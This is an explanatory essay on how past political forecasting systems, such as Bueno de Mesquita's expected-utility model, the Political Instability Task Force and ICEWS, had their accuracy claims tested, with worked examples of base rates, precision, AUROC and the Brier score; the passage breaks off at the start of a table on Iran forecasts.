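# How earlier computer systems for political forecasting were validated: the accuracy claims and what reviewers found

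## Three forecasting systems and what an accuracy figure can mean

Political forecasting systems are computer programs that estimate how a negotiation will end, or which countries are likely to fall into civil war, revolution or some other breakdown over the coming months or years. People wanted such forecasts before the programs existed. The historian Sherman Kent, who directed the Office of National Estimates at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967, believed that new work in the social sciences let scholars forecast human behavior much more accurately than before. Scoblic (2018), in *Beacon and Warning*, calls the office's predictive record "decidedly mixed". From the 1980s American agencies also tried computer models, and the people who built or bought them tended to defend them with a single accuracy figure, such as 80 or 90 percent.

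That accuracy figure matters because a president or a general who receives a forecast usually cannot check the reasoning behind it. The forecast may draw on millions of news stories, or on a separate game calculated for every pair of participants in a dispute. But leaders can look at the forecaster's record. Those who take advice from AI systems are in much the same position, so the older systems are worth studying, because outsiders have had enough time to check what their accuracy figures meant.

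### Who built the systems, and for whom

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built a bargaining model usually called the expected-utility model. It covers a dispute over a single issue, with the possible outcomes placed along a line, such as from no trade concessions to full market access. Experts supply three numbers for each participant: the position the participant currently argues for, the influence it could exert if everyone tried as hard as they could, and the issue's salience, or how high a priority it is for that participant. The program uses these numbers to compute a predicted settlement, which is also a point on the line.

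According to a 2007 profile from the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita was a senior fellow, the CIA tested the model against its own analysts and the Pentagon also hired him. He sold forecasts to companies too, through his firm, Mesquita & Roundell, which charged at least $50,000 for a project involving two issues. Its past clients included Union Carbide and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The model's headline accuracy figure is about 90 percent. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, traces it to evaluations in the CIA context that covered more than 1,700 cases, but says its meaning is "not as clear as I would like" because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. The same problem affects accuracy figures for other models.

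The Political Instability Task Force, first called the State Failure Task Force, is a group of academics and contractors that began working for the US government in 1994. The CIA funded and managed it. In *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States* (2008), Marshall, a member since 1998, writes that the group aims to anticipate serious instability two years in advance. It classifies country-years (one country observed in one year) and tries to forecast onsets, meaning the start of an episode of instability in a country that had been stable. Instability includes civil wars, genocides, the collapse of central authority and the sudden end of a democracy.

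The Task Force's best-known model appeared in 2010, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues. It uses only four inputs: the type of regime, the infant mortality rate, whether four or more neighboring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority. From these it produces a risk score, which analysts can use to rank the world's countries from most to least endangered. The headline figure is "over 80% accuracy". Schrodt (2013), in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, slides for a State Department workshop, dates the active use of the Task Force's forecasting models to about 2005.

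The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) was the military's project. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started it in 2007. Schrodt, a political scientist who worked on the system, puts its funding at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and calls ICEWS the largest quantitative project on conflict since the 1970s. The Office of Naval Research later took over and paid for the work through 2013, according to Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on one research team's blog. Several contractors took part in the first phase, and Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories then continued the project with partners that included a group at Duke University.

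ICEWS uses software to convert news stories into records of who did what to whom, and when. Schrodt (2010), in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data*, quotes the project's director as saying that it had 6.5 million stories for the years 1998 to 2006, about a hundred times more than any earlier dataset that the director knew of. The Duke group combined these records with data on political institutions, economies, elections, borders and trade. According to Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, the models at that stage covered 29 countries in the area of the US Pacific Command. For each country, they forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis up to three months ahead.

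The Pacific and Southern Commands tried out ICEWS in 2010 and 2011, and Lockheed began to move parts of it into a planning network at Strategic Command. The AFCEA trade article *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* reports that ICEWS later became a program of record, meaning it had a regular place in the defense budget. By then its forecasts covered most of the world.

Lockheed Martin's own product page, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, gives two different figures for the accuracy of the combined forecasts. The figure is "more than 80 percent" near the top and "greater than 90%" further down, in the description of the forecasting component. A third figure, also above 80 percent, measures how accurately the software turns news stories into event records. The page doesn't define accuracy for any of the three figures or give the number of times the forecast events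 occurred.

### The yardsticks, in one invented example

Suppose a model covers 1,000 country-years, and an onset follows in 20 of them. The base rate, or the share of all cases in which the event happens, is then 2 percent. Goldstone and colleagues found a similar rate in real data, counting 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years, or 1.9 percent. Suppose also that the model flags 200 country-years as dangerous, including 16 of the 20 that an onset followed.

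| | Onset followed | No onset followed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 796 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts, of events and non-events, that proved right. Here that is 16 plus 796 out of 1,000, or 81 percent. The hit rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of onsets that the model had flagged, here 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which an onset then happened, here 16 out of 200, or 8 percent. The other 184 flagged cases, or 92 percent, are false alarms. A sponsor who wants to promote the model will probably report its 81 percent accuracy rather than its 8 percent precision.

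A rule that answers "no onset" every time would miss all 20 onsets but get the other 980 cases right. Its accuracy would be 98 percent, 17 points higher than the model's, though it would be useless for forecasting. A simple rule like this is called a baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without the baseline's score for comparison. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* covers 25 countries in half-monthly periods, about 6 percent of which contained a crisis. Accuracy usually exceeded 90 percent, but always answering "no crisis" would have been right about 94 percent of the time. According to the abstract, precision and recall were too low and too inconsistent for practical use.

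The invented model is still useful. A country it flags is four times as likely as the average country to see an onset (8 percent against 2), and an analyst who can watch only 200 cases closely would do well to watch those. Whether 184 false alarms are too many depends on the response to them. A closer look by a desk officer takes few resources, but an evacuation or a troop movement takes an enormous amount. *Estimating State Instability*, a 2012 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, made a similar judgment, saying that quantitative approaches had "helped to sound alarms, but not to develop policies, plans, or strategies".

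Precision also depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test. If the same model were tested on 20 onsets and only 60 stable country-years, with the same error rates as before, it would still flag 16 onsets but raise only about 11 false alarms, because there are so few stable cases. Accuracy would stay at 81 percent, but precision would rise from 8 percent to 59. The "no onset" rule's accuracy would fall from 98 percent to 75, so the model would appear to beat the rule even though it hadn't improved. Before relying on results from a sample rich in events, a reader has to recalculate them for the real base rate.

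Accuracy also depends on the cut-off, the level of risk above which the analyst flags a case. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (2013), Ward, Metternich and colleagues used a well-known statistical model of civil war to forecast the years 2000 to 2009. James Fearon and David Laitin had designed the model to explain wars, not to forecast them. The period had 1,310 cases and 40 civil war onsets. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts at four cut-offs.

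| Cut-off | Onsets flagged | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 of 40 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 2 of 40 | 29 | 5% | 6% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 15 of 40 | 245 | 38% | 6% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 24 of 40 | 495 | 60% | 5% | 61% |

Accuracy falls as the model catches more wars, so the version that misses 38 of the 40 has the highest figure in the accuracy column. Always predicting "no onset" would have been 97 percent accurate here too. Ward and colleagues give the accuracy as 79 percent in a table and about 60 percent in their prose. The counts suggest that the lower figure belongs to the 0.05 cut-off, although the table uses 0.1. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell which cut-off it came from.

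Another measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC), doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The invented example has 20 onsets and 980 stable cases, which make 19,600 possible pairs of one onset and one stable case. If the model only outputs a flag or no flag, it ranks the onset higher in 12,736 pairs and ties in 6,128. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81. The "no onset" rule ties on every pair, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it is right in 980 of the 1,000 cases.

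A weakness of AUROC is that it does not depend on the base rate. If there were ten times as many stable country-years and the error rates stayed the same, the invented model's AUROC would still be 0.81, but its precision would fall below 1 percent. AUROC is also easy to mistake for accuracy because the two figures are often similar. Schrodt lists the Task Force and ICEWS together as methods that "tend to converge on about 80% accuracy". In the slides, however, the Task Force's 80 percent is labeled an AUC, while accuracy for ICEWS is defined as correct predictions divided by all predictions. Because these are different measures, the matching figures are not evidence that the systems perform alike.

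The expected-utility model's forecasts are points on a line rather than yes-or-no answers, so its accuracy figure depends on how close a forecast had to come to the actual settlement to count as right. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how close a baseline would have come, such as "no change" or the average of the participants' starting positions. A figure of 90 percent could reflect great skill, a generous margin, or a set of disputes whose outcomes most informed people would have guessed.

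### Kinds of test

What a number is worth also depends on who ran the test and what they could know beforehand. The evidence on these systems comes from seven kinds of test:

- A client's review, in which an agency that used the forecasts compares them with what happened. It can show whether the forecasts held up on questions the agency cared about, but outsiders often cannot see the cases.
- Forecasts published in advance. These rule out hindsight, though the builder still chooses which forecasts to publish.
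- A contest on shared data, in which several models and some simple rules receive the same inputs. It can show whether a complicated model forecasts any better than an average.
- Retrodiction, in which builders apply a model to past events whose outcomes they could already know. It shows that the model can fit history, which is weak evidence about the future.
- A held-out test, on past data that the builders set aside when they fitted the model. This is stronger than retrodiction, provided there was no leakage, meaning that no information from the test cases reached the model or its builders before the test.
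- Re-analysis, in which other researchers rerun a published model on the original data or on newer data. It can expose leakage, plain mistakes and accuracy that fades with time.
- Live scoring, in which someone other than the builder collects forecasts before the events and scores them afterwards. This comes closest to a leader's own situation. It is slow, and when the events are rare it can take years to gather enough of them to judge.

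## The CIA's review of the expected-utility model

The 90 percent accuracy figure for Bueno de Mesquita's model comes mainly from a review by a client, the CIA. Stanley Feder, a political analyst there, began using the model in the early 1980s and compared its forecasts with what later happened. His results depend partly on the form of the model's answers, because a point on a line is easier to score than a page of an analyst's prose.

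### From experts' scores to a forecast

A forecast starts with interviews, in which experts supply each player's position, influence and salience. According to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, Bueno de Mesquita doesn't ask them about the history of the conflict or what they think will happen. He says that experts who disagree sharply about the outcome can still agree on the inputs. After one CIA project, he had his students collect the same information from news reports, and over 90 percent of them got the same results he had. This suggests that other people can repeat the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are accurate.

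Take an invented trade dispute with three players, where 0 means no concessions and 100 means full market access.

| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers' union | 0 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Finance ministry | 40 | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Exporters | 100 | 80 | 50% | 40 |

The weighted mean position is the average of the players' positions, each weighted by influence times salience. Here it is (40 × 0 + 15 × 40 + 40 × 100) / 95, or about 48. If the weights were influence alone, the mean would be 57.5. The weighted median is the position at which the running total of weight, counted from one end of the line, passes half of the total, here 47.5. The union's weight is 40, and adding the ministry's brings the running total to 55, so the weighted median is the ministry's position, 40.

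These two numbers describe the starting point, before any bargaining. The model then compares the players in pairs. In each pair, player A weighs challenging player B, which means demanding that B adopt A's position, against leaving B alone. Bueno de Mesquita gives the expected utility (the average value to A, allowing for the odds) of a challenge as:

```
EU(A challenges) = (1 − S_B) × U_wins
                 + S_B × P_A × U_wins
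                 + S_B × (1 − P_A) × U_loses
```

S_B is the issue's salience for B, which the model treats as the probability that B resists. B gives in with probability 1 − S_B. P_A is A's estimate of the probability that A wins if B resists. It depends on the two sides' relative power and on the support they expect from third parties. U_wins is the value to A of getting its way, and U_loses is the value to A of having to accept B's position.

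The expected utility of leaving B alone is:

```
EU(A does not challenge) = Q × U_status quo
                         + (1 − Q) × [T × U_improves + (1 − T) × U_worse]
```

Q is the probability that the status quo continues, which the model sets at 0.5 unless there is an independent measure. T is the probability that, if the status quo changes, it changes in A's favor. U_status quo, U_improves and U_worse are the values to A of no change, a change for the better and a change for the worse.

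T depends on where the players stand on the line. The model assumes that players care about their own security as well as the issue, so a player that moves without being pushed will move toward the weighted median. If the median lies between A and B, B moves closer to A and T is 1. If B is between A and the median, B moves away from A and T is 0. If A is between B and the median, B could end up nearer to A or farther away, so T is 0.5.

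Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives A's expected gain from a challenge. In the trade example, suppose winning is worth 1 to either side, losing 0, the status quo 0.5 and a change for the better 0.7. For simplicity, suppose the ministry puts its whole weight behind the union, whose position is nearer to its own. The union's chance of beating the exporters is then 55/95, or 0.58. The exporters resist half the time, so a challenge is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.79, to the union. Doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.60. The union's expected gain from a challenge is therefore 0.19.

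The exporters, unlike the union, do better by not making a challenge. The union resists 80 percent of the time and the exporters' chance of winning is 0.42, so a challenge is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.42, or about 0.54, against 0.60 for doing nothing. The exporters have more raw influence (80 against 50), but the union has more reason to challenge because it cares more about the issue and has the ministry's support.

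The real program makes four such calculations for each pair, because each player works out its own expected gain and estimates the other's. The two sides can therefore misjudge each other. The number of calculations grows quickly as players are added. An analysis of Iran's nuclear program had 80 players, which makes 3,160 pairs and 12,640 calculations per round.

Players respond to these calculations by making proposals and accepting or rejecting the ones they receive. Accepted proposals change the players' positions, and a new round begins. According to Science News, each proposal has a small cost, and the game ends when no player thinks another is worth making. The forecast is the set of proposals accepted by then.

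Bueno de Mesquita says the model succeeds because a computer doesn't get bored or forget, whereas human analysts can follow only five or six key players at a time. But Branislav Slantchev, a game theorist at the University of California at San Diego, told *Science News* that anyone who had all of that expert information "should be able to predict fairly well how the issue would be resolved." He still thought the model would do better than the experts, mainly because it strips out their ideological and cultural prejudices.

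Slantchev's remark points to the most important test of this model, which is whether it forecasts settlements better than the weighted mean. The weighted mean of 48 uses the same inputs and no game theory. If it forecasts as well as the full program, the program's accuracy comes from the experts' numbers, and its thousands of calculations add no accuracy. The published accounts of the CIA's review compare the model with the agency's analysts, not with the weighted mean. Researchers later compared it with the mean on European Union decisions.

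### What the 90 percent counted

Feder reported his results in *Factions and Policon*, a classified 1987 article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* that became public in 1995 in a collection of declassified articles. He called the model Policon, the original name of a company that Bueno de Mesquita had founded in 1981 with Jacek Kugler and A. F. K. Organski. Feder wrote about the subject again in 2002, after leaving the agency.

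Feder said in the Hoover Institution profile that the CIA tested the model on "scores of issues" in real time. This was a major strength of the review, because the forecasts came before the events and nobody could have adjusted the inputs to fit a known result.

Users also applied the model to hard questions. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) lists 18 examples from government and other uses. They include how fully France would take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative (the American missile defense program), what stand Pakistan would take on the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, who would win Nicaragua's 1990 election and what crude oil would cost. He offers the list in reply to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had compared a 90 percent hit rate to forecasting no rain in Phoenix. The list doesn't show how many of the answers amounted to a forecast that things would stay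 roughly as they were.

The meaning of a "right" forecast also varied with the question. Whether a coup succeeds is a yes-or-no question, France's participation is a matter of degree, and the oil price is a number. For each kind of question, someone had to decide how close a forecast must be to the outcome to count as right.

Feder used two standards, which he explained with an archery metaphor. A forecast could be on target, meaning in the neighborhood of the actual outcome, or it could hit the bull's-eye. By Bueno de Mesquita's account, the results were:

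| | On target | Bull's-eye |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | about 90% | about 60% |
| The analysts who supplied its inputs | about 90% | about half the model's rate |

The widely quoted 90 percent is the share of forecasts that were on target. If a forecast on a line from 0 to 100 counted as on target when it fell within 25 points of the settlement, a rule that always answers 50 would be on target whenever the settlement lay between 25 and 75. That range is half the line, and it probably contains more than half of all settlements, since negotiations often end in compromise. With a 40-point margin, the same rule would be on target for any settlement from 10 to 90. In the trade example, a settlement at 60 would put the weighted mean, the weighted median and the fixed answer of 50 all on target under the 25-point margin.

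None of these margins comes from Feder. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the assessments don't define accuracy, so a reader can't work out how a rule that used no knowledge of the cases would have scored.

Accounts also differ on the number of cases. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, writes that Feder tested the model more than 1,200 times during his time at the CIA, again with 90 percent accuracy.

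| Count | What it refers to | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Scores of issues" | The CIA's real-time test | Feder, in the Hoover Institution profile |
| Well over 1,000 | Feder's uses of the model since the early 1980s | Science News |
| More than 1,200 | Feder's tests while at the CIA | Bueno de Mesquita, in the chapter on intelligence analysis |
| More than 1,700 | Cases behind the 90 percent figure | Bueno de Mesquita, in the article on the new model |
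| More than 2,000 | Bueno de Mesquita's predictions of all kinds | Hoover Institution |

These counts may be consistent, because one issue can produce several forecasts and people kept using the model for decades. But the comparison with the analysts goes back to an article written in 1987, so it is probably based on the dozens of issues rather than the 1,700 cases.

If "scores" means 80 issues, a measured accuracy of 90 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 81 to 95 percent. With 1,700 independent cases, the range would shrink to between 89 and 91 percent. Eighty issues would still be more than enough to distinguish a 60 percent rate from a 30 percent rate. The small sample is therefore a less serious problem than the missing definition of a hit, which more cases would not fix.

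### Who did the scoring

Bueno de Mesquita attributes the 90 percent to "independent auditors". Feder spent twenty years as a political analyst and National Intelligence Officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, which writes estimates for the whole intelligence community. He was independent in that he worked for the model's customer, but he was also one of its heaviest users and a public advocate of it. This is no reason to doubt his honesty, but it would be better for someone else to judge the near misses, particularly since the criteria for them are unpublished.

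In 2002 Feder wrote that the CIA had not taken up such methods more widely because in the agency's culture an analyst was "someone who writes reports", while people who used models were "methodologists". He may well have been right, but the analysts may also have seen little to gain, because they were on target as often as the model.

Some of Feder's other claims are harder to assess. He wrote that a head of government is vulnerable when the model forecasts a policy far from that leader's position, and that this kind of analysis had predicted the fall of governments "several times in the past 20 years." He counted only the successes, not the governments that looked vulnerable and survived. Bueno de Mesquita credits the passage to Feder's 1995 publication, but the company did not exist in 1975, so the words fit the 2002 article better. Small confusions like this are common in accounts of the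 CIA's review.

Feder also valued the model for reasons largely unrelated to its hit rate. Analysts could change an input and see whether the forecast changed, which gave them a list of political factors to watch. Supplying inputs for each player separately also helped them avoid assuming that the future would resemble the past. A client might reasonably pay for those benefits even if the forecasts were no better than its own staff's.

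Accounts of the model often mention a second independent evaluation, by academics. In *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, Ray and Russett (1996) answered the charge that scholars of international relations had failed to foresee the end of the Cold War, and they presented the model as one sign that the field could predict. They reviewed published forecasts and noted that a graduate student, Manuel Orozco, had replicated the software behind one set of them, which is useful evidence that the method did not depend on anything secret.

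However, their article is a weak second opinion on the CIA's figure, because its agreement with Feder's article means less when it cites that article as a source. It also cites a good deal of Bueno de Mesquita's own work and relies for one statement on a telephone conversation with the chairman of the consulting company.

Outsiders cannot recompute the 90 percent figure or test a simple rule on the same questions without the original cases. In a freedom of information request titled *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, McKelvey asked the CIA for the software, training manuals and studies of Policon from 1978 to 1990. The request's public page shows two initial responses from the agency, an estimated completion date in October 2023 and no released records.

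### Green's criticism and the reply

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, made the best-known criticism of the model's accuracy figure in 2002. He thought the model should be judged by whether it outperformed the experts. In Feder's evaluation, the government analysts who supplied the data were also accurate about 90 percent of the time, so Green concluded that the model and the experts did equally well.

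Bueno de Mesquita replied, in both *Judging Judgment* and the article on the new model, that Green had left out half of Feder's findings. Feder found that the model hit the bull's-eye twice as often as the analysts did, and that when the model and the experts disagreed, the model proved right. Since those experts were the only source of the model's inputs, he argued, the model must have extracted something from their knowledge that they had not.

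Given what Feder reported, the reply is fair, because Green's conclusion holds only for the on-target standard. But if the model's advantage lies entirely in the bull's-eyes, as the reply implies, the figure that sets it apart is 60 percent against 30. On the measure behind the 90 percent figure that its admirers quote, the model tied with the people it was meant to outperform.

The claim about disagreements adds less than it seems to. If the model was on target and the experts off it every time the two disagreed, the model's accuracy would exceed the experts' by exactly the share of cases in which they disagreed. Both scored about 90 percent, so that share must have been tiny, perhaps a handful of issues out of 80. If "right" instead meant "closer to the outcome", the claim largely repeats the bull's-eye result. *Science News* repeats the claim in a stronger form, that the model "always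 turned out to be correct", without giving the number of disagreements.

The bull's-eye result is the best evidence for the model, but some of the gap between 60 and 30 percent may reflect the form of the answers rather than a better understanding of Pakistan. Feder said in the Hoover Institution profile that the CIA's analyses, "even when they were right, were vague compared to the model's forecasts". An analyst who writes that Pakistan will probably harden its stand can hardly hit a bull's-eye, because that forecast doesn't specify a point on a line, while the model always produces one.

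Vagueness probably also raised the analysts' score for being on target, which was 90 percent, because a vague forecast is easy to count as a success once the outcome is known. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) warns that ambiguous forecasts let people "give themselves the benefit of the doubt" when they interpret their predictions. The same vagueness could have held the analysts to 30 percent on the other standard.

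The CIA could have run a cleaner test at the time by asking each analyst to mark a forecast on the same scale the model used, before anyone ran the program. Someone who didn't know which forecasts were the model's could then have measured how far each one was from the outcome. The test could also have included the weighted mean, because the inputs were already on file.

The model still has the advantage of forcing a precise answer, although precision does not by itself make a forecast more accurate. Policymakers can act on a specific forecast more easily than on a vague one, and they can tell afterwards whether it was wrong.

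### How accurate ordinary intelligence forecasts are

American records can't show whether 90 percent was a surprising score for analysts. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the US intelligence community has never systematically checked the accuracy of its estimates. Officials had long considered the task hopeless. One official, Abbot Smith, estimated in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of output would require reviewing at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser respond that four people, each scoring one judgment a day, would have kept up.

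They also object to scoring forecasts as hits and misses, the method that produced the 90 percent figure. If an event happens, a forecaster who called it almost certain deserves more credit than one who called it merely likely, but a simple count treats them alike. They recommend measures such as the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

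Canada has better data. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers reports that 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The internal versions of these reports gave most forecasts a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

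Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. They mostly coded separate forecasts, but both coded the same 50 as a check and agreed on 90 percent of them. Of the 1,514 forecasts in the final set, 94 percent were on the correct side of even odds. The AUROC was 0.94 overall. It was somewhat higher for senior analysts than for junior ones (0.951 against 0.909) and for easier questions than for harder ones (0.966 against 0.913), but even the lowest of these scores is high.

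The published statistics imply a base rate of about 40 or 60 percent, so a rule that always gave the more common answer would have been right about 60 percent of the time. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't come from a large number of non-events, as many high figures do. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always gave the base rate as the probability. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, because events they called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied.

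The 60 percent baseline is easy to beat, though. Analysts could phrase a forecast as something happening or not happening, so the outcomes could be balanced between yes and no even if most of them involved no change. Always predicting no change would have got many of these questions right, very likely including the one about the offensive war.

Mandel and Barnes also report the forecasts they left out, so readers can see how much the scoring rules matter. Of 1,943 forecasts with numbers attached, 381 had outcomes too ambiguous to call, usually because the wording was imprecise. Counting all of them as misses would cut the accuracy from 94 percent to about 76. That would be too harsh, and when the researchers gave them partial scores instead, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. Nobody can make the same calculation for Feder's review, because the published accounts don't include how its ambiguous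 cases were handled.

Canadian analysts' 94 percent accuracy does not show that they outperformed the expected-utility model, at 90 percent, because the questions and the definitions of a correct answer were different. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the problem with two equally skilled forecasters. The best possible forecaster of coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25, while the best possible forecaster of whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace gets a better score, about 0.07.

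The Canadian study does show that professional analysts can be right more than 90 percent of the time without a model. That makes Feder's figure for the CIA's own analysts easier to believe and the model's 90 percent less impressive. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew 3,622 more forecasts from intelligence reports and scored the 2,013 that the researchers could code, this time translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts again did very well, with some underconfidence as before, and the researchers found no support for the idea that the analysts scored well mainly because their topics were easy.

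## Forecasts published before the outcome was known

Outsiders can't recheck the cases behind the CIA's 90 percent figure, but Bueno de Mesquita has also published many forecasts that anyone can compare with what happened. He calls this daring to be embarrassed. In a 2011 online debate about political forecasting (Cato Unbound, *About this Issue*), he urged other researchers to do the same and said that those who hadn't were the ones avoiding competition.

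The main advantage of a dated forecast is that the forecaster can't have adjusted it to fit the result. Retrodiction lacks that protection, even when everyone is honest. The *Financial Times* once asked its readers to pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the guess closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be 50 and the best answer 33. But readers who expect others to say 33 should say 22, and so on down to 0, which is game theory's standard answer. The right answer was about 18, and Philip Tetlock cited this as a reason to doubt game theory as a forecasting tool.

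Bueno de Mesquita replied that readers who expected many ties at 0 had a good reason to guess higher. He also showed that averaging the first four or five steps of the reasoning gives 20.06 or 17.37, close to the real answer. He may be right about the readers. The calculation would have been impressive if he had published it before the contest, but he knew the answer when he chose where to stop. Averaging the first two steps gives 28, and averaging the first ten gives 10.

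Even a forecast dated before the event is incomplete evidence of accuracy, because the forecaster still chooses which forecasts to make public. Only in July 2011, five months after Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak fell, did Bueno de Mesquita disclose that he had correctly warned an investment group's portfolio committee in May 2010 that the regime faced replacement within a year. He had based that forecast on a different theory, about how leaders keep power, and not on the bargaining model. In another private forecast, in early 1993, he wrongly told a corporate client that the Clinton administration's health care plan would pass. Outsiders don't know how many private forecasts he made.

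A forecast without a deadline is also hard to score. In the 1996 book *Red Flag over Hong Kong*, Bueno de Mesquita and two co-authors forecast that Hong Kong's press would largely become a tool of the state. Ten years later, Reporters Without Borders still described journalists there as free, so the forecast looked wrong. It has looked much better since 2021, when police arrested executives of *Apple Daily*, the best-known pro-democracy newspaper, and the paper closed.

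### The succession to Khomeini

Bueno de Mesquita published his most famous forecast in a political science journal in 1984, when Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic of Iran, was in his eighties. According to Science News, the model predicted that Ali Khamenei and "a little-known cleric", Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, would succeed Khomeini as the country's leaders. Most experts supposedly thought this very unlikely because Khomeini had already chosen another successor.

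Khomeini died in June 1989, and Khamenei succeeded him as supreme leader. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Policy Prescription for Post-Khomeini Iran* described Rafsanjani as the country's "key power broker", and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that constitutional changes were widely expected to make him Iran's first executive president. He won the election that summer. The forecast was a real success, since it had correctly named both men five years earlier.

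But the retelling makes the forecast look harder than it was. According to Pars Times, the Assembly of Experts did not choose the designated successor, Ayatollah Hosein Ali Montazeri, until 1985, the year after the forecast. Rafsanjani was already prominent as speaker of parliament, and Khamenei was president. A CIA report from December 1983 described them as rivals for power who strongly influenced policy on the war with Iraq, the economy and the succession. The agency considered both men too junior as clerics to succeed Khomeini directly and saw Montazeri as the front-runner. In a second assessment, also from before Khomeini's death, the CIA expected Montazeri to inherit the title but thought Rafsanjani most likely to wield power.

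How well the forecast did therefore depends on what "succeed" means. If it meant that both men would be powerful after Khomeini, the forecast was right, but the CIA's analysts would hardly have been surprised by it. If it meant that Khamenei would take over Khomeini's office, the forecast was much bolder, because Khomeini first had to drop Montazeri, which he did in March 1989, and the constitution had to change to let a more junior cleric serve. But on that stricter reading the forecast was wrong about Rafsanjani, who became president and not supreme leader. The popular version counts the forecast as right about both men, which is true only on the looser reading, yet presents it as being as bold as the stricter one.

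### Copenhagen and Pakistan

In a talk on October 6, 2009, two months before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, Bueno de Mesquita said, "Copenhagen will produce a feel-good agreement. The media will love it" (Carnegie Council, *The Predictioneer's Game*, 2009). He added that the agreement would mean nothing. His book of the same title, which he had submitted in manuscript in late summer 2008, also forecast that the summit would fail.

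The summit ended with the Copenhagen Accord, a short political statement that relied on voluntary pledges, had no penalties for missing them, and was merely taken note of by the conference. Bueno de Mesquita was right about the lack of enforcement but wrong about the media, which mostly reported the summit as a failure. In 2010 he counted the forecast as a success on the grounds that he had predicted the summit would fail. But in the talk he had predicted a popular agreement without substance, which is somewhat different. Whether the accord meant "nothing" is also debatable, since governments built the 2015 Paris Agreement on the same kind of voluntary pledge.

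He says the forecast went against mainstream opinion when he wrote the book, which may well be true of 2008. By October 2009 pessimism was common, and in mid-November world leaders meeting in Singapore conceded that there would be no binding treaty that year. The book therefore deserves more credit than the talk. He could also have made the argument in the talk without a computer. He said that agreements everyone signs either require no change from most countries or can't be enforced, and pointed out that the earlier Kyoto treaty had required no cuts from 137 of its 175 signatories. The outcome supports his view of treaties, but it is little evidence of whether the program adds anything to that view.

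The book's forecasts for Pakistan in 2010 and 2011 covered the government's pursuit of Taliban and al-Qaeda militants, among other things. Bueno de Mesquita reviewed them in an epilogue to the paperback, which he wrote in February 2010, the second month of the two-year forecast. He later wrote that they had "proven to be quite accurate". In his 2010 article, he didn't repeat the forecasts or explain what would have counted as a miss.

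The forecasts also depended on the Obama administration's decisions about troops. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock explain why conditional forecasts are hard to score. If a government does something close to the stated condition and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always insist that the condition wasn't met.

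One scorer could call Pakistan's pursuit of militants in those two years serious, and another could call it halfhearted. The army had attacked militants in Swat and South Waziristan in 2009, but through 2011 it put off a major offensive in North Waziristan, where some of the most dangerous groups were based. In May 2011 American forces found and killed Osama bin Laden in a Pakistani garrison town. The Pakistan forecasts shouldn't count for or against the model until someone checks the book's exact wording against events over the full two years.

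### Iran's nuclear program and its leaders

In the October 2009 talk, Bueno de Mesquita also repeated three forecasts about Iran that he had made at the TED conference that February, and he added some detail. The forecasts contain at least six separate claims.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
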